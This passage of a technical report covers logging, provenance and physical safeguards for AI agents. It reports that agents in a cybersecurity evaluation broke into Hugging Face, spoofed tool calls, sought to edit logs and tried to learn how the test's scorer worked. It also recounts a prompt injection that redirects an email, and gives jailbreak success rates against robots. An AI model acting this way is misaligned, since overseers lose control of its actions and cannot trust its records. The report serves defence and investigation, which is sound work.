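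| Services submit each receipt to several independent logs | One dishonest log can't hide a receipt | More submissions and queries, and more places that hold the metadata |

Sello's current software doesn't guarantee a complete answer. Figuera expects that a later version could use signed answers based on SCITT's companion document on queries, which has reached final editing at the IETF.

### Privacy and erasure

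A log that outsiders can search may also expose the people it is meant to protect. If an entry is a plain hash of a payment amount or an address from a staff directory, an outsider can hash each possible value and look for a match. A payment of up to $10,000 has only about a million possible amounts in cents. Adding random bytes, as in Farley's optional mode, prevents this guessing, but the owner must keep those bytes to verify the entry later.

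Halo-record keeps a hash and a redacted summary of each argument. According to Help Net Security, Halo-record redacts by matching common formats for secrets and personal data, which could miss a sensitive sentence in an email. SCITT lets an issuer submit only the hash of a sensitive statement and keep the text elsewhere. Agent Flight Recorder encrypts the contents and can disclose individual events.

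The metadata needed to find an entry is not encrypted. A Sello receipt shows which service signed it and a hash of the agent's token. If the agent uses one token at a clinic, a pharmacy and a law firm, anyone reading the log can link the three. Using a separate token for each service would make this harder, although readers might still link the receipts by their timing. Figuera also proposes private information retrieval, a technique for searching a database without revealing the query. It would hide what the owner is searching for from the log operator, but it would take considerable computation and wouldn't stop someone who has obtained the token from searching for its receipts.

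Deleting data is harder with an append-only log. If Ana asks the company to delete her data, removing her entry would break the chain. aiAuthZ avoids this by calculating each entry's hash from a digest of the contents and storing the encrypted contents separately. After the retention period, it deletes the contents, marks the entry as redacted and records the redaction in the chain, which still passes verification.

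The digest remains, so someone could still recover a guessable value such as Ana's address by testing guesses against it. To prevent that, the digest should include a random value that the operator deletes along with the contents. The log would still show that a call took place, when it happened and whether the system allowed it, and these facts may also be personal data.

Copies of an encrypted receipt on a public log may persist indefinitely, so the owner can make the receipt unreadable only by destroying the key that decrypts it. Sello encrypts receipts to the owner's long-term key, so destroying that key to erase Ana's entry would also make every other receipt encrypted to it unreadable. Using separate keys for smaller groups of receipts would limit the loss but give the owner more keys to protect.

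## From an accepted command to a physical effect

Even a complete and signed log of tool calls does not record their physical effects. If a tool moves a robot arm or opens a valve, several more programs and some hardware lie between the logged call and its effect. Any of them can fail or take commands from someone else.

### From a function call to a motor

Suppose a user asks a warehouse robot to put a box on shelf 2, and the model calls a function named "move to" with the shelf as its argument. After the gate approves the call, it passes through four stages:

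1. **Planner.** A motion planner turns the destination into a trajectory, which is a timed list of joint positions that avoids known obstacles.
2. **Middleware.** ROS 2, a widely used open-source framework for robots, carries the trajectory between programs, which it calls nodes.
3. **Controller.** Many times a second, a controller compares each joint's position with the trajectory and calculates a correction.
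4. **Drive and motor.** A motor drive turns the correction into electric current.

The link to the user's request usually disappears in the first two stages. ROS 2 gives each long-running goal a unique identifier, but the planner normally sends the controller a new goal with a new identifier. The trajectory message has no field for the tool call that led to it. If the arm hits someone, an investigator may have to match the call to the motion by time alone, which is unreliable if a second agent or a person with a joystick was also sending commands. Developers can preserve the link by having each program log the identifier of the command it received with a hash of the command it sent.

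The path from command to effect is shorter for a valve. The call "open" becomes a write to one memory location in an industrial controller, which then powers the valve's actuator. The controller's own program may write to the same location for other reasons, so its memory doesn't show what opened the valve.

### Authenticated commands in ROS 2

Approval of the command "move to shelf 2" doesn't cover the trajectory the planner computes from it, so the controller needs its own way to reject trajectories from unauthorized senders on the robot's network. In ROS 2, the SROS2 tools provide authentication, encryption and access control between nodes.

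According to *Cybersecurity of Teleoperated Quadruped Robots* (2026), many research and operational teams skip SROS2 because every participant needs a certificate and someone has to write the permission files.

The protection also adds delay. *Security and Performance Considerations in ROS 2* (2018) found that SROS2 almost doubled latency in some cases. *Offensive Robot Cybersecurity* (2025) measured a mean latency 4.19 times the unprotected level when the same security layer ran inside a virtual private network. In *Real-Time Patient Monitoring with Heterogeneous Systems Using DDS-Based Communication* (2026), most of the extra delay was a fixed amount per message, so it was noticeable in 32-byte messages and hard to detect in larger ones. Motion commands are often small and frequent, so this delay affects them more than it affects camera images.

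SROS2 has had weaknesses of its own. *Cybersecurity of Teleoperated Quadruped Robots* describes three design flaws, published in 2022, that let a participant keep access without authorisation, and a 2025 demonstration in which a tampered copy of the set-up tool leaked the robot's keys. Such a copy could plausibly reach real robots. *Seeing is Not Believing* (2026) found that about 4,400 ROS software images from outside the main verified publishers accounted for 7.6 million of 74.7 million downloads, although it presents no evidence that they are malicious.

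Even when SROS2 works perfectly, a certificate identifies only a node. If injected text makes the model choose the wrong shelf, the controller still accepts the trajectory because it comes from the genuine planner.

### Message signing for drones

MAVLink is a protocol that carries commands between a ground station and a drone's autopilot. Version 1 had no authentication. Version 2 can add 13 bytes to each message, which hold a link number, a timestamp and a 48-bit signature. MAVLink's *Message Signing (Authentication)* defines the signature as

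*s* = first 48 bits of *H*(*K* ‖ header ‖ payload ‖ checksum ‖ link ‖ time),

where *K* is a secret key and *H* is SHA-256. Despite its name, this is a keyed hash, and *Zero Trust for Multi-RAT IoT* (2026) notes that all devices in the network have to share the key. A signed command therefore can't prove to an investigator that the ground station sent it. MAVLink also advises developers to remove signatures before messages go into telemetry logs, so that attackers can't collect them. This helps protect the key, but it leaves a log with no evidence that its commands were authentic.

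The 13 bytes take about 5 milliseconds to send over a radio link at 19.2 kilobits per second, the slowest rate that *Zero Trust for Multi-RAT IoT* lists. Public-key signatures would give outsiders better evidence but take much longer to compute and send. *Post-quantum authentication for MAVLink C2*, a post on the ArduPilot autopilot project's forum, reports that a signature designed to resist quantum computers takes 509 microseconds to compute, compared with 1.1 microseconds for a keyed hash. The signature is 4,627 bytes long and would take almost two seconds to send over the same link. The post proposes using it only for critical commands, such as arming the motors or changing waypoints.

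A command with a valid signature can also arrive late. Under MAVLink's rules, a receiver accepts a signed message up to a minute old if nothing newer has arrived on the same stream. An attacker who intercepted the link could hold back a command to descend and release it 50 seconds later, when the drone was above a crowd.

PX4, another widely used autopilot, disables message signing by default. PX4's *MAVLink Message Signing* explains that enabling it requires a setting and a key that the user loads over USB. If the setting is on but no key is loaded, the autopilot accepts every message. It always accepts three types of message unsigned, including collision warnings. In March 2026, ICS-CERT's *PX4 Autopilot Missing authentication for critical function* recorded the lack of authentication by default as a vulnerability.

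### Vehicle networks and industrial protocols

Many of a car's control units share a network called a CAN bus, whose basic messages identify their type but don't authenticate their sender. The car industry's AUTOSAR standard adds a counter and a shortened keyed hash. One of its profiles uses 8 bits for the counter and 24 for the hash, together filling four of the eight data bytes in a classic CAN message. A random guess at the hash has about a 1 in 17 million chance of being correct. Newer CAN FD messages hold up to 64 bytes, so the same protection can take up a much smaller share of each one.

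Factories and utilities often have no such protection. The US cybersecurity agency CISA published guidance on the problem in February 2026. MeriTalk reports that the agency found many operators still using old protocols without basic authentication, even though secure versions have existed for over two decades. CISA interviewed owners and operators to learn why, according to WaterISAC's *CISA Releases “Barriers to Secure OT Communication” Guidance for Owners and Operators* (2026). Help Net Security's *Why secure OT protocols still struggle to catch on* lists cost and the fear of interrupting operations among the obstacles.

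A cheaper option is to keep the old equipment and add a gateway that authenticates traffic between parts of the network. Help Net Security points out that the gateway doesn't protect communication outside its coverage. In the valve example, an attacker with access to the cable between the gateway and the controller could still send "open".

### Limits, interlocks and the Simplex design

A physical limit can stop a dangerous command even when it comes from a legitimate sender and passes authentication. Regardless of who sent the command or why, a mechanical stop prevents a robot arm from reaching too far, and an interlock can cut the arm's power when someone opens the safety gate.

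The Simplex design, which Lui Sha described in *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity* (2001), applies the same idea to software. It combines a complex controller that performs well but that nobody can fully verify with a simple controller that engineers have verified. A monitor decides which of them controls the machine. Let *R* be the set of states from which the simple controller can always bring the machine to safety. The monitor applies the rule

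*u* = *u*(complex), if the machine is certain to remain in *R* until the next check;

*u* = *u*(simple), otherwise,

where *u* is the command that reaches the motors.

Suppose an arm under a language model's direction moves towards a stationary person at speed *v*. If the safety system reacts in time *t* and can slow the arm at rate *a*, the arm travels a further

*vt* + *v*²/(2*a*)

before it stops. At 1 metre per second, with a reaction time of 0.1 seconds and braking at 2 metres per second squared, this is 0.35 metres. The monitor must take over before the gap is that small, and earlier if the person might step forward.

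Engineers can prove this property without analysing the language model, so it holds even if an attacker controls the model completely. The proof assumes that the sensor measures the gap correctly and that the brakes perform as expected with a heavy load. It also covers only the hazards that the engineers included in *R*. For example, an arm that gently pours the wrong chemical into a tank might never leave the safe set.

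### RoboGuard

A speed limit can't enforce a rule such as "do not block an emergency exit", because the rule depends on where the exits are. Ravichandran, Robey and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Guardrails for LLM-Enabled Robots*, present RoboGuard, which checks a model's plan against rules of this kind:

1. A designer writes general rules and describes the functions the robot can call.
2. As the robot explores, it builds a map of regions and objects. A second language model, which never reads the user's prompt, applies the rules to the map and writes formal constraints. If there is a person in region 3, a constraint might be "never go to region 3".
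3. Ordinary software combines the constraints into one formula, φ = φ₁ ∧ φ₂ ∧ … ∧ φₙ, and checks the proposed plan against it step by step.
4. If the plan satisfies φ, the robot follows it. Otherwise, the software substitutes a plan that does.

Ravichandran and colleagues prove that the resulting plan always satisfies φ. The remaining failures occur when the second model writes the wrong constraints, for example because it doesn't recognise that a hammer can be a weapon.

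RoboGuard was tested on a robot planner that used GPT-4o, now an old model. The 70 harmful requests included colliding with a person and finding the most harmful place for a bomb. Each request was tried in three simulated environments, giving 210 trials per attack. RoboPAIR is an automated method for finding prompts that bypass a robot's safety training.

| Attack | Success without RoboGuard | Success with RoboGuard |
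|---|---|---|
| Direct request | 1.3% | 0.2% |
| Fixed template that disguises the request | 82.3% | 0.9% |
| RoboPAIR, prepared without access to RoboGuard | 92.3% | 2.3% |
| RoboPAIR with access to RoboGuard's internal state | Not measured | 5.2% |

On a real wheeled robot, RoboPAIR succeeded with all 35 harmful requests when there was no guard and with none when RoboGuard was on. With so few trials, the true success rate with RoboGuard on could still be about 8%. The robot completed all ten safe tasks with and without RoboGuard, but ten tasks are too few to show how often RoboGuard would block legitimate work. Without the second model's written reasoning, the success rate of attacks in one set of environments rose from 4.3% to 12.8%.

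RoboGuard depends on an accurate map. In one test, the user told the robot to find a person and collide with them. RoboGuard allowed the robot to explore at first because the map contained nobody, then added a constraint once the robot detected someone. If the camera missed a person, RoboGuard would add no constraint. Ravichandran and colleagues also acknowledge that their formal language may not suit hazards that depend on the robot's dynamics, such as momentum. A Simplex monitor could cover those hazards.

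### What an acknowledgement proves

Suppose the gate approves a command to open the valve and the industrial controller replies. In Modbus, a common industrial protocol, the normal reply to a command that switches one output is a copy of that command, sent after the controller updates its memory. If the controller signed this reply, the signature would prove that it had accepted the command, but the valve might still be stuck.

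The 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant shows how serious the difference between a command and its physical effect can be. When the plant stopped sending the signal that held a relief valve open, a control-room light went out, and the operators thought the valve had closed. But it had jammed open, and the reactor lost coolant through it for more than two hours.

A robot's report of success can be similarly misleading. A ROS 2 node may report a successful movement because the joints reached their target positions, even though the box slipped out of the gripper on the way.

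### Confirmation by independent sensors

Better evidence comes from a sensor that measures the effect itself. A switch on the valve's stem shows that the stem moved, while a flow meter in the pipe shows that liquid is passing through. If the command ran at time *t*₀, the runtime can count the effect as confirmed when

|*y*(*t*) − *ŷ*| ≤ ε for some *t* between *t*₀ + *a* and *t*₀ + *b*,

where *y* is the measured flow, *ŷ* the expected flow, ε the permitted error, and *a* and *b* the earliest and latest plausible delays. The runtime should also check that the flow was different before the command, or it might credit the agent with opening a valve that was already open.

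The sensor should not send its reading through the controller it is meant to check, because an intruder in the controller could falsify both the acknowledgement and the measurement. The Stuxnet malware recorded normal readings at an Iranian enrichment plant and replayed them while it damaged the centrifuges. Signed readings with fresh timestamps can expose a replay on the network, but they don't help if someone tampers with what the sensor measures, for example by holding a photograph in front of a camera.

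Comparing different physical quantities makes deception harder. If 40 litres a minute leave a tank with a base of 2 square metres, and nothing flows in, the level should fall by 10 centimetres in five minutes. An attacker who falsifies the flow reading must also falsify the level reading to match.

Timing limits what such a check can establish. A short window may miss a slow effect, while a long one may include an unrelated change, such as a worker opening the valve by hand. If two commands run 0.3 seconds apart and the controller's and sensor's clocks differ by half a second, the records can't show which command caused the change. The surroundings can also change after the gate approves a call, for instance when someone steps into the arm's path, so the safety system has to keep checking during the motion.

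Confirmation also comes too late for an action that nobody can undo. Sometimes the runtime can divide the action into steps, such as opening the valve by 5% and confirming the flow before opening it fully. Dropping a load can't be divided, so independent sensors have to check beforehand that the area below is clear.

### Recording duties in the EU Machinery Regulation

The European Union's Machinery Regulation will make some of these limits and records compulsory. It takes effect on 20 January 2027, according to EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026). Under the regulation's rules on control systems, nothing may prevent a machine from stopping once it has received a stop command, and a lost network connection must not create a hazard. Autonomous machines with "self-evolving behaviour or logic" must also stay within their defined task and movement space.

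The regulation requires machinery to collect evidence of any intervention in its software, whether legitimate or not. A log of interventions and safety-software versions must cover the five years after each upload. For machines with self-evolving behaviour, manufacturers must also enable recording of data on the decisions of software-based safety systems, and that data must remain available for one year.

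These records are only for showing compliance when a national authority makes a reasoned request, so the rules don't give an injured worker access to them. They may also omit the tool call. If a language model decides when to open a valve and a separate program keeps the pressure safe, the one-year rule covers the safety program's decisions but not the model's. It is also unclear whether a model whose weights stay fixed after installation counts as self-evolving.

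The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) moves the AI Act's requirements for high-risk AI in machinery, including those on logging, into the Machinery Regulation through further legislation that must apply by 2 August 2028. Social Europe's *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe’s Workers* criticises the delay, using the hypothetical example of a forklift whose AI braking system fails to recognise a person and leaves no record that could identify the cause. The one-year rule might require such a record from January 2027, but only if the braking software counts as self-evolving.

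## Reconstructing what an agent did

After a harmful tool call, an investigator has to work out what happened from whatever records survive. Suppose the agent has emailed its summary to the attacker instead of Ana Ruiz. The investigator needs to know:

- what the model saw, including the web page, the tool definitions, and the model's version and settings
- why it chose the email tool and that address
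- whose authority the call used, including the access token, any approval and the policy in force
- what changed as a result, which here means who received the email

Many agents keep only a flat log, a list of events in the order they happened. Such a log might show that an agent fetched a page, called the model and then sent an email, but not how those events are connected.

### A run as a graph

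W3C PROV, which the World Wide Web Consortium published in 2013, is a general vocabulary for such connections. It describes a history with three kinds of node: entities, which are pieces of data; activities, which are processes; and agents, which are the people or software responsible. The run that emailed the attacker becomes a small graph:

| Link in the graph | PROV relation | Evidence for it |
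|---|---|---|
| The fetch read a link from the user's request and returned the page | used, wasGeneratedBy | The runtime can log it |
| The model call read a prompt with the request and the page, and wrote a response | used, wasGeneratedBy | The runtime can log it |
| The email call followed from that response | wasInformedBy | The call's identifier |
| The recipient's address came from the hidden line on the page | wasDerivedFrom | Tracking of labels, or a comparison of the texts |
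| The agent acted for the user | actedOnBehalfOf | The access token |

A flat log contains the events in the first three rows but may not connect them. It omits the fourth row, so if the agent had read two pages, the investigator would have to search both for the address. Even the graph does not show whether the user wanted this email, because the last row would also be true of an email to Ana.

*PROV-AGENT* (Souza, Gueroudji and colleagues, 2025) extends PROV to language models. It adds node types for the agent, each tool execution, each model call, the prompt, the response and the model itself. A developer marks a tool with one line of code and sends model calls through a wrapper, and the software records the links automatically. Users can trace a result back to the prompts and data behind it, or a bad decision forward to everything it affected.

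The system's first application was a metal 3D printer at Oak Ridge National Laboratory. A model helps decide how to print each layer, and each decision informs the next, so one error could spread through thousands of layers. The evaluation was preliminary, and the live connection from the printer's sensors to the simulation was still under development.

PROV-AGENT links each response to its whole prompt, so it would connect the attacker's email address equally to the user's request, the web page and every tool description. It adds no node type for permissions or approvals, although PROV allows developers to define their own.

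### OpenTelemetry and MCP

Many companies already monitor their software with OpenTelemetry, an open standard for traces. A trace consists of spans, each recording one operation, its start and end times, and the operation that contained it. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* defines a span for each model call that generates a response or requests a tool call. Related conventions cover agents and tool executions.

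By default, these conventions leave out message text and tool arguments and results, which can be very large and may contain private data. Unless a developer chooses to record this content, the email to Ana and the email to the attacker produce nearly identical spans, with the same tool name and successful outcome. Busy services also often keep only a sample of their traces to save storage. Sampling is reasonable for measuring speed, but it could discard the one run an investigator needs.

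The conventions are also still changing. They had "Development" status in May 2026, according to the database company Greptime (2026), and TrueFoundry describes the same status after the conventions moved to their own repository. One release renamed the field that identifies a model's provider, so a search for the old name would miss newer records.

OpenTelemetry added conventions for MCP in the same series of releases. The client puts a trace identifier in the metadata of its request, and the server attaches the identifier to its own spans, so the work of both appears in one trace. The identifier is unsigned, and a server can ignore it or report false spans under it. The July 2026 version of MCP deprecates the protocol's own feature for sending log messages from server to client, and directs developers to OpenTelemetry or, for local servers, the standard error stream.

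| What the investigator needs | PROV-AGENT | OpenTelemetry | MCP messages, if someone stores them |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the model saw | The prompt, and the model's name and settings | The messages, if the developer turned content on | Tool definitions and results, but not the rest of the context |
| Why it chose the call | The model call that preceded it | The order and nesting of operations | Nothing |
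| Whose authority applied | The agent's identity | A user identifier, if the developer adds one | The access token, which a log should not store in full |
| What changed | The tool's output and the later steps that used it | The tool's result or error | The server's account of the result |

An operator could combine these formats by storing OpenTelemetry's identifiers in a PROV graph, along with hashes of the token and the approval. The investigator would still need the mail server's record to confirm who received the email.

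### What influenced a decision and what supports it

Wang and colleagues' review of 71 works, *From Agent Traces to Trust*, separates what influenced a decision from what supported it in the record of a run. The full graph of the run shows how each action came about, and a reduced version keeps only the evidence for it. An investigator needs both versions because two runs can rest on the same evidence but have entirely different causes.

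The review defines nine relations between the parts of a run and explains how an investigator can establish each one. The runtime can directly log which data a step used and produced. To show that a decision depended on a source, someone usually has to repeat the step without that source or track the flow of information. A person or a model has to read both a source and a claim to judge whether the source supports the claim. The agent's own statements, such as a citation in its answer, are the weakest evidence.

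None of the nine relations is specifically for authorisation. The closest is support, since a user's request can support a condition for taking an action. An investigator using this scheme would have to record the token, the policy and the approval as separate items and connect them to the call.

The distinction affects how a company should spend its logging budget. Storing a run token by token instead of step by step costs more but doesn't reveal what caused a decision or whether the evidence was good. Wang and colleagues recommend logging each step and spending the rest of the budget on the ability to replay runs and on a fixed procedure for human reviewers. Without replay, auditors can reconstruct the order of events but can't establish that the hidden line caused the email.

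Wang and colleagues identify three gaps in the research:

- **Few systems combine several uses of provenance.** One system may block unsafe calls and another may check citations, but few do both with detailed records. The evidence for this gap is limited because the comparison lists only each system's main purpose.
- **No benchmark in the catalogue tests the whole chain.** The catalogue covers 26 benchmarks and datasets. A benchmark for memory, for example, generally lacks the attacks needed to test whether a poisoned memory influenced a tool call.
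- **Few systems report traces that reveal tampering.**

The review started from 15 chosen works and followed citations, so it can't show that a type of system doesn't exist. Epistemic Guard and Agent Flight Recorder, for example, both protect their records against later changes.

### How well models find faults in traces

A long run can produce more text than a person can read, so investigators increasingly give the trace to another model. *TRAIL* (2025) tests this with 148 OpenTelemetry traces in which people marked 841 errors. The model has to identify the step where each error occurred and assign the error to one of more than 20 categories, such as planning mistakes or tool misuse. The best model in the original test, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored only 11% on getting both right. That model is now old, so the figure is a poor guide to current models' ability.

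The length of the traces adds to the difficulty. *Holistic Evaluation and Failure Diagnosis of AI Agents* (2026), which uses TRAIL to test a newer method of diagnosis, reports that traces from software-repair tasks are markedly longer and contain more tool calls than those from research tasks. It scores the location and category of an error both separately and together. An investigator may need only the location, since they can then read that step themselves.

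The errors in TRAIL are mostly ordinary agent mistakes, so a high score would not show that a model could investigate a run in which the agent had falsified its own trace, as happened in July 2026.

### The records of the Hugging Face intrusion

That month, OpenAI models undergoing a cybersecurity evaluation broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Several organisations then tried to reconstruct what the models had done, each using different records.

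| Records | What they covered | What was missing |
|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face's own logs, plus agent logs it retrieved from an outside machine | About 17,600 actions in about 6,280 clusters | Part of the agent logs, and the instructions and reasoning behind the actions |
| Files that the agents left in two public repositories | 510 of 544 files, uploaded in under nine hours | The first entry into Hugging Face, and the contents of many encrypted files |
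| Transcripts and messages from OpenAI | About 1,300 agent runs with the models' reasoning, and over 70,000 messages and files | The time of each action, small parts of most transcripts, and some communication through other services |

Hugging Face relied heavily on the agents' own logs to reconstruct the intrusion. Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (2026) reproduces a summary in which the company explains that the agents had worked from a third party's machine. While stopping the intrusion, Hugging Face retrieved some of the agents' logs from that machine, then matched the commands in them with records from its own servers. If the agents had deleted those logs first, the reconstruction would have been much less detailed.

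Even data that Hugging Face had logged could be hard to find. noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* reports that a simple search recovered only 25% of the stolen secrets, because much of the logged traffic was encoded. Investigators recovered four times as many after working out how to decode it. Several monitoring systems had also raised alerts during the intrusion, but nobody combined them in time.

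When Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July, it knew that an autonomous agent had carried it out, but it could not tell from the logs who was responsible or which model the agent used. OpenAI linked the intrusion to its own agents four days later, after investigating suspicious activity on its systems. It found Hugging Face credentials among files that its agents had stored with another company, and Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of those credentials. OpenAI's server name also appeared in Hugging Face's evidence. Signed agent identities would not necessarily have sped up the identification, because an agent that uses stolen credentials does not need to present its own.

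Investigators also drew different conclusions about motive from the records. Hugging Face inferred from the agent's actions that it wanted to steal the solutions to its test. Investigators from METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI and could read the models' reasoning. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) concludes that the agents mainly wanted to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked. Written reasoning can omit the real cause of a decision, but the investigators had reasoning from many agents and could compare it with the agents' messages to one another.

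The transcripts also explained a pattern that puzzled outsiders. The security company HiddenLayer collected the public files, and its *Dead Drops in Public* (2026) describes an attacker that kept repeating its own work, as if it had no memory of earlier steps. HiddenLayer listed several possible explanations, including many copies of a model running in parallel, but could not choose between them from the files alone. METR found that about 700 agents had taken part. HiddenLayer also notes that it can't independently prove where the files came from, which a signature might have helped to establish.

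To test how complete its records were, METR picked 100 messages at random and searched the transcripts for the action that had written each one. It estimated that it had a bit over 90% of the agents' activity on their main message board. Resets of the agents' computing environments, which erased recent history, caused some of the gaps. To put events in order, METR had to estimate the time of each action, and it checked its method against 20 exact times that OpenAI retrieved.

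The records' integrity was harder to establish. Besides the spoofed tool calls in at least 96 transcripts, METR found agents that wanted to delete or edit logs afterwards. It saw no successful attempt but couldn't rule one out. Hashes held by an outside witness could have exposed later edits, but not the spoofed calls, because those were already false when recorded.

METR also couldn't replay the agents' decisions. About 95% of the agents ran on an internal research model that OpenAI deactivated and encrypted after the incident, so METR couldn't query it to repeat a decision with one message removed. Deactivating and encrypting the model made sense as a safety measure, but it ruled out the best test of what had influenced the agents.

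### Models as investigators

Both investigations depended on language models to read the records. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes running analysis agents over the whole action log, which took hours instead of the usual days. The company first tried commercial models, but their safety filters blocked the requests because the logs were full of real attack commands. It switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model it could run on its own machines. This also kept the stolen credentials in the logs from leaving the company.

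METR used GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the incident, for the analysis and spent roughly $400,000 in credits. The agents wrote well over a thousand pages, but they made errors that the investigators didn't notice for some time. One agent missed a large amount of data while preparing a chart, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts.

A third, subtler error concerned an agent in the incident that had used stolen credentials to propose a change to private code and had given the change a harmless-sounding description. The model summarising the transcript didn't make clear that this was deceptive. METR found that GPT-5.6 Sol often adopted the viewpoint of the agent it was reviewing, and METR could not rule out that the model had deliberately misled the investigators. A safer procedure would have models from different developers examine the same records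 and cite exact log entries for each finding, so that a person could check the most serious findings.

### Record-keeping under the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act requires logs for high-risk AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants or assess people's creditworthiness. An ordinary email assistant is not high-risk. The duties for listed high-risk uses were due to apply in August 2026, but an amendment postponed them to 2 December 2027. For AI in regulated products, the date is now 2 August 2028.

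Three articles contain the main logging duties:

- **Article 12** requires a high-risk system to be technically able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime. The records have to help identify risks and substantial modifications, and support monitoring once the system is in use.
- **Article 19** requires the provider, usually the company that developed the system, to keep the automatically generated logs that are under its control.
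- **Article 26** requires the deployer, the organisation that uses the system, to do the same, and to monitor how the system operates.

Under the EU AI Act, providers and deployers of high-risk systems must keep logs for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless other law provides otherwise. Article 12 lists minimum log contents only for certain systems that identify people remotely from biometric data. For other systems, it doesn't mention tool arguments or approvals. A developer could argue that both are necessary to identify risks, and a regulator might agree, but the text leaves room for much less detailed records.

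The Act requires providers and deployers to keep only the logs "under their control", which may not cover everything an agent did. If a hiring agent uses one company's model and another company's email server, the deployer may hold the runtime's log, while the model's provider and the mail company hold the rest. The mail company may be neither a provider nor a deployer under the Act, so these articles wouldn't require it to keep anything. The Hugging Face investigation depended on evidence scattered in this way. The Act probably wouldn't have required logs of OpenAI's evaluation either, since it generally exempts testing before a system reaches the market.

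None of the three articles requires hashes, signatures or a copy outside the company. An ordinary editable log can therefore satisfy them if the system generates it automatically, it covers the relevant events and the company keeps it long enough. Article 15 requires high-risk systems to resist attacks by unauthorised outsiders, which may mean protecting the logs from intruders, but it doesn't prevent the operator from editing them. A company that gives a regulator misleading information can be fined, but the regulator first has to discover that the log is false.

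### Audit standards

Audit standards are stricter about protecting logs than the AI Act's logging articles. PCI DSS, the security standard for businesses that handle payment cards, requires those businesses to protect audit logs from unauthorised changes, use software that raises an alert if existing entries change, and keep the logs for at least 12 months. A shopping agent that handles card numbers therefore can't rely on a plain text log that any administrator can edit undetected.

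Under ISO/IEC 42001, a 2023 standard for managing AI systems, organisations record event logs at least while a system is in use and decide when else to record them. The standard doesn't prescribe a format that would let an outsider trace a tool call. ISO/IEC 27001, the general standard for information security, has a control for producing, storing, protecting and analysing logs. An auditor checks whether these controls exist and work, typically by examining a sample of records.

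These audits still rely on the operator's own systems. A company could meet the standards with restricted access, backups and alerts, even if a few senior administrators working together could change both the log and the alerts. The guidance that accompanies ISO/IEC 27001 suggests cryptographic hashes, append-only files and public transparency records as optional ways to protect logs.
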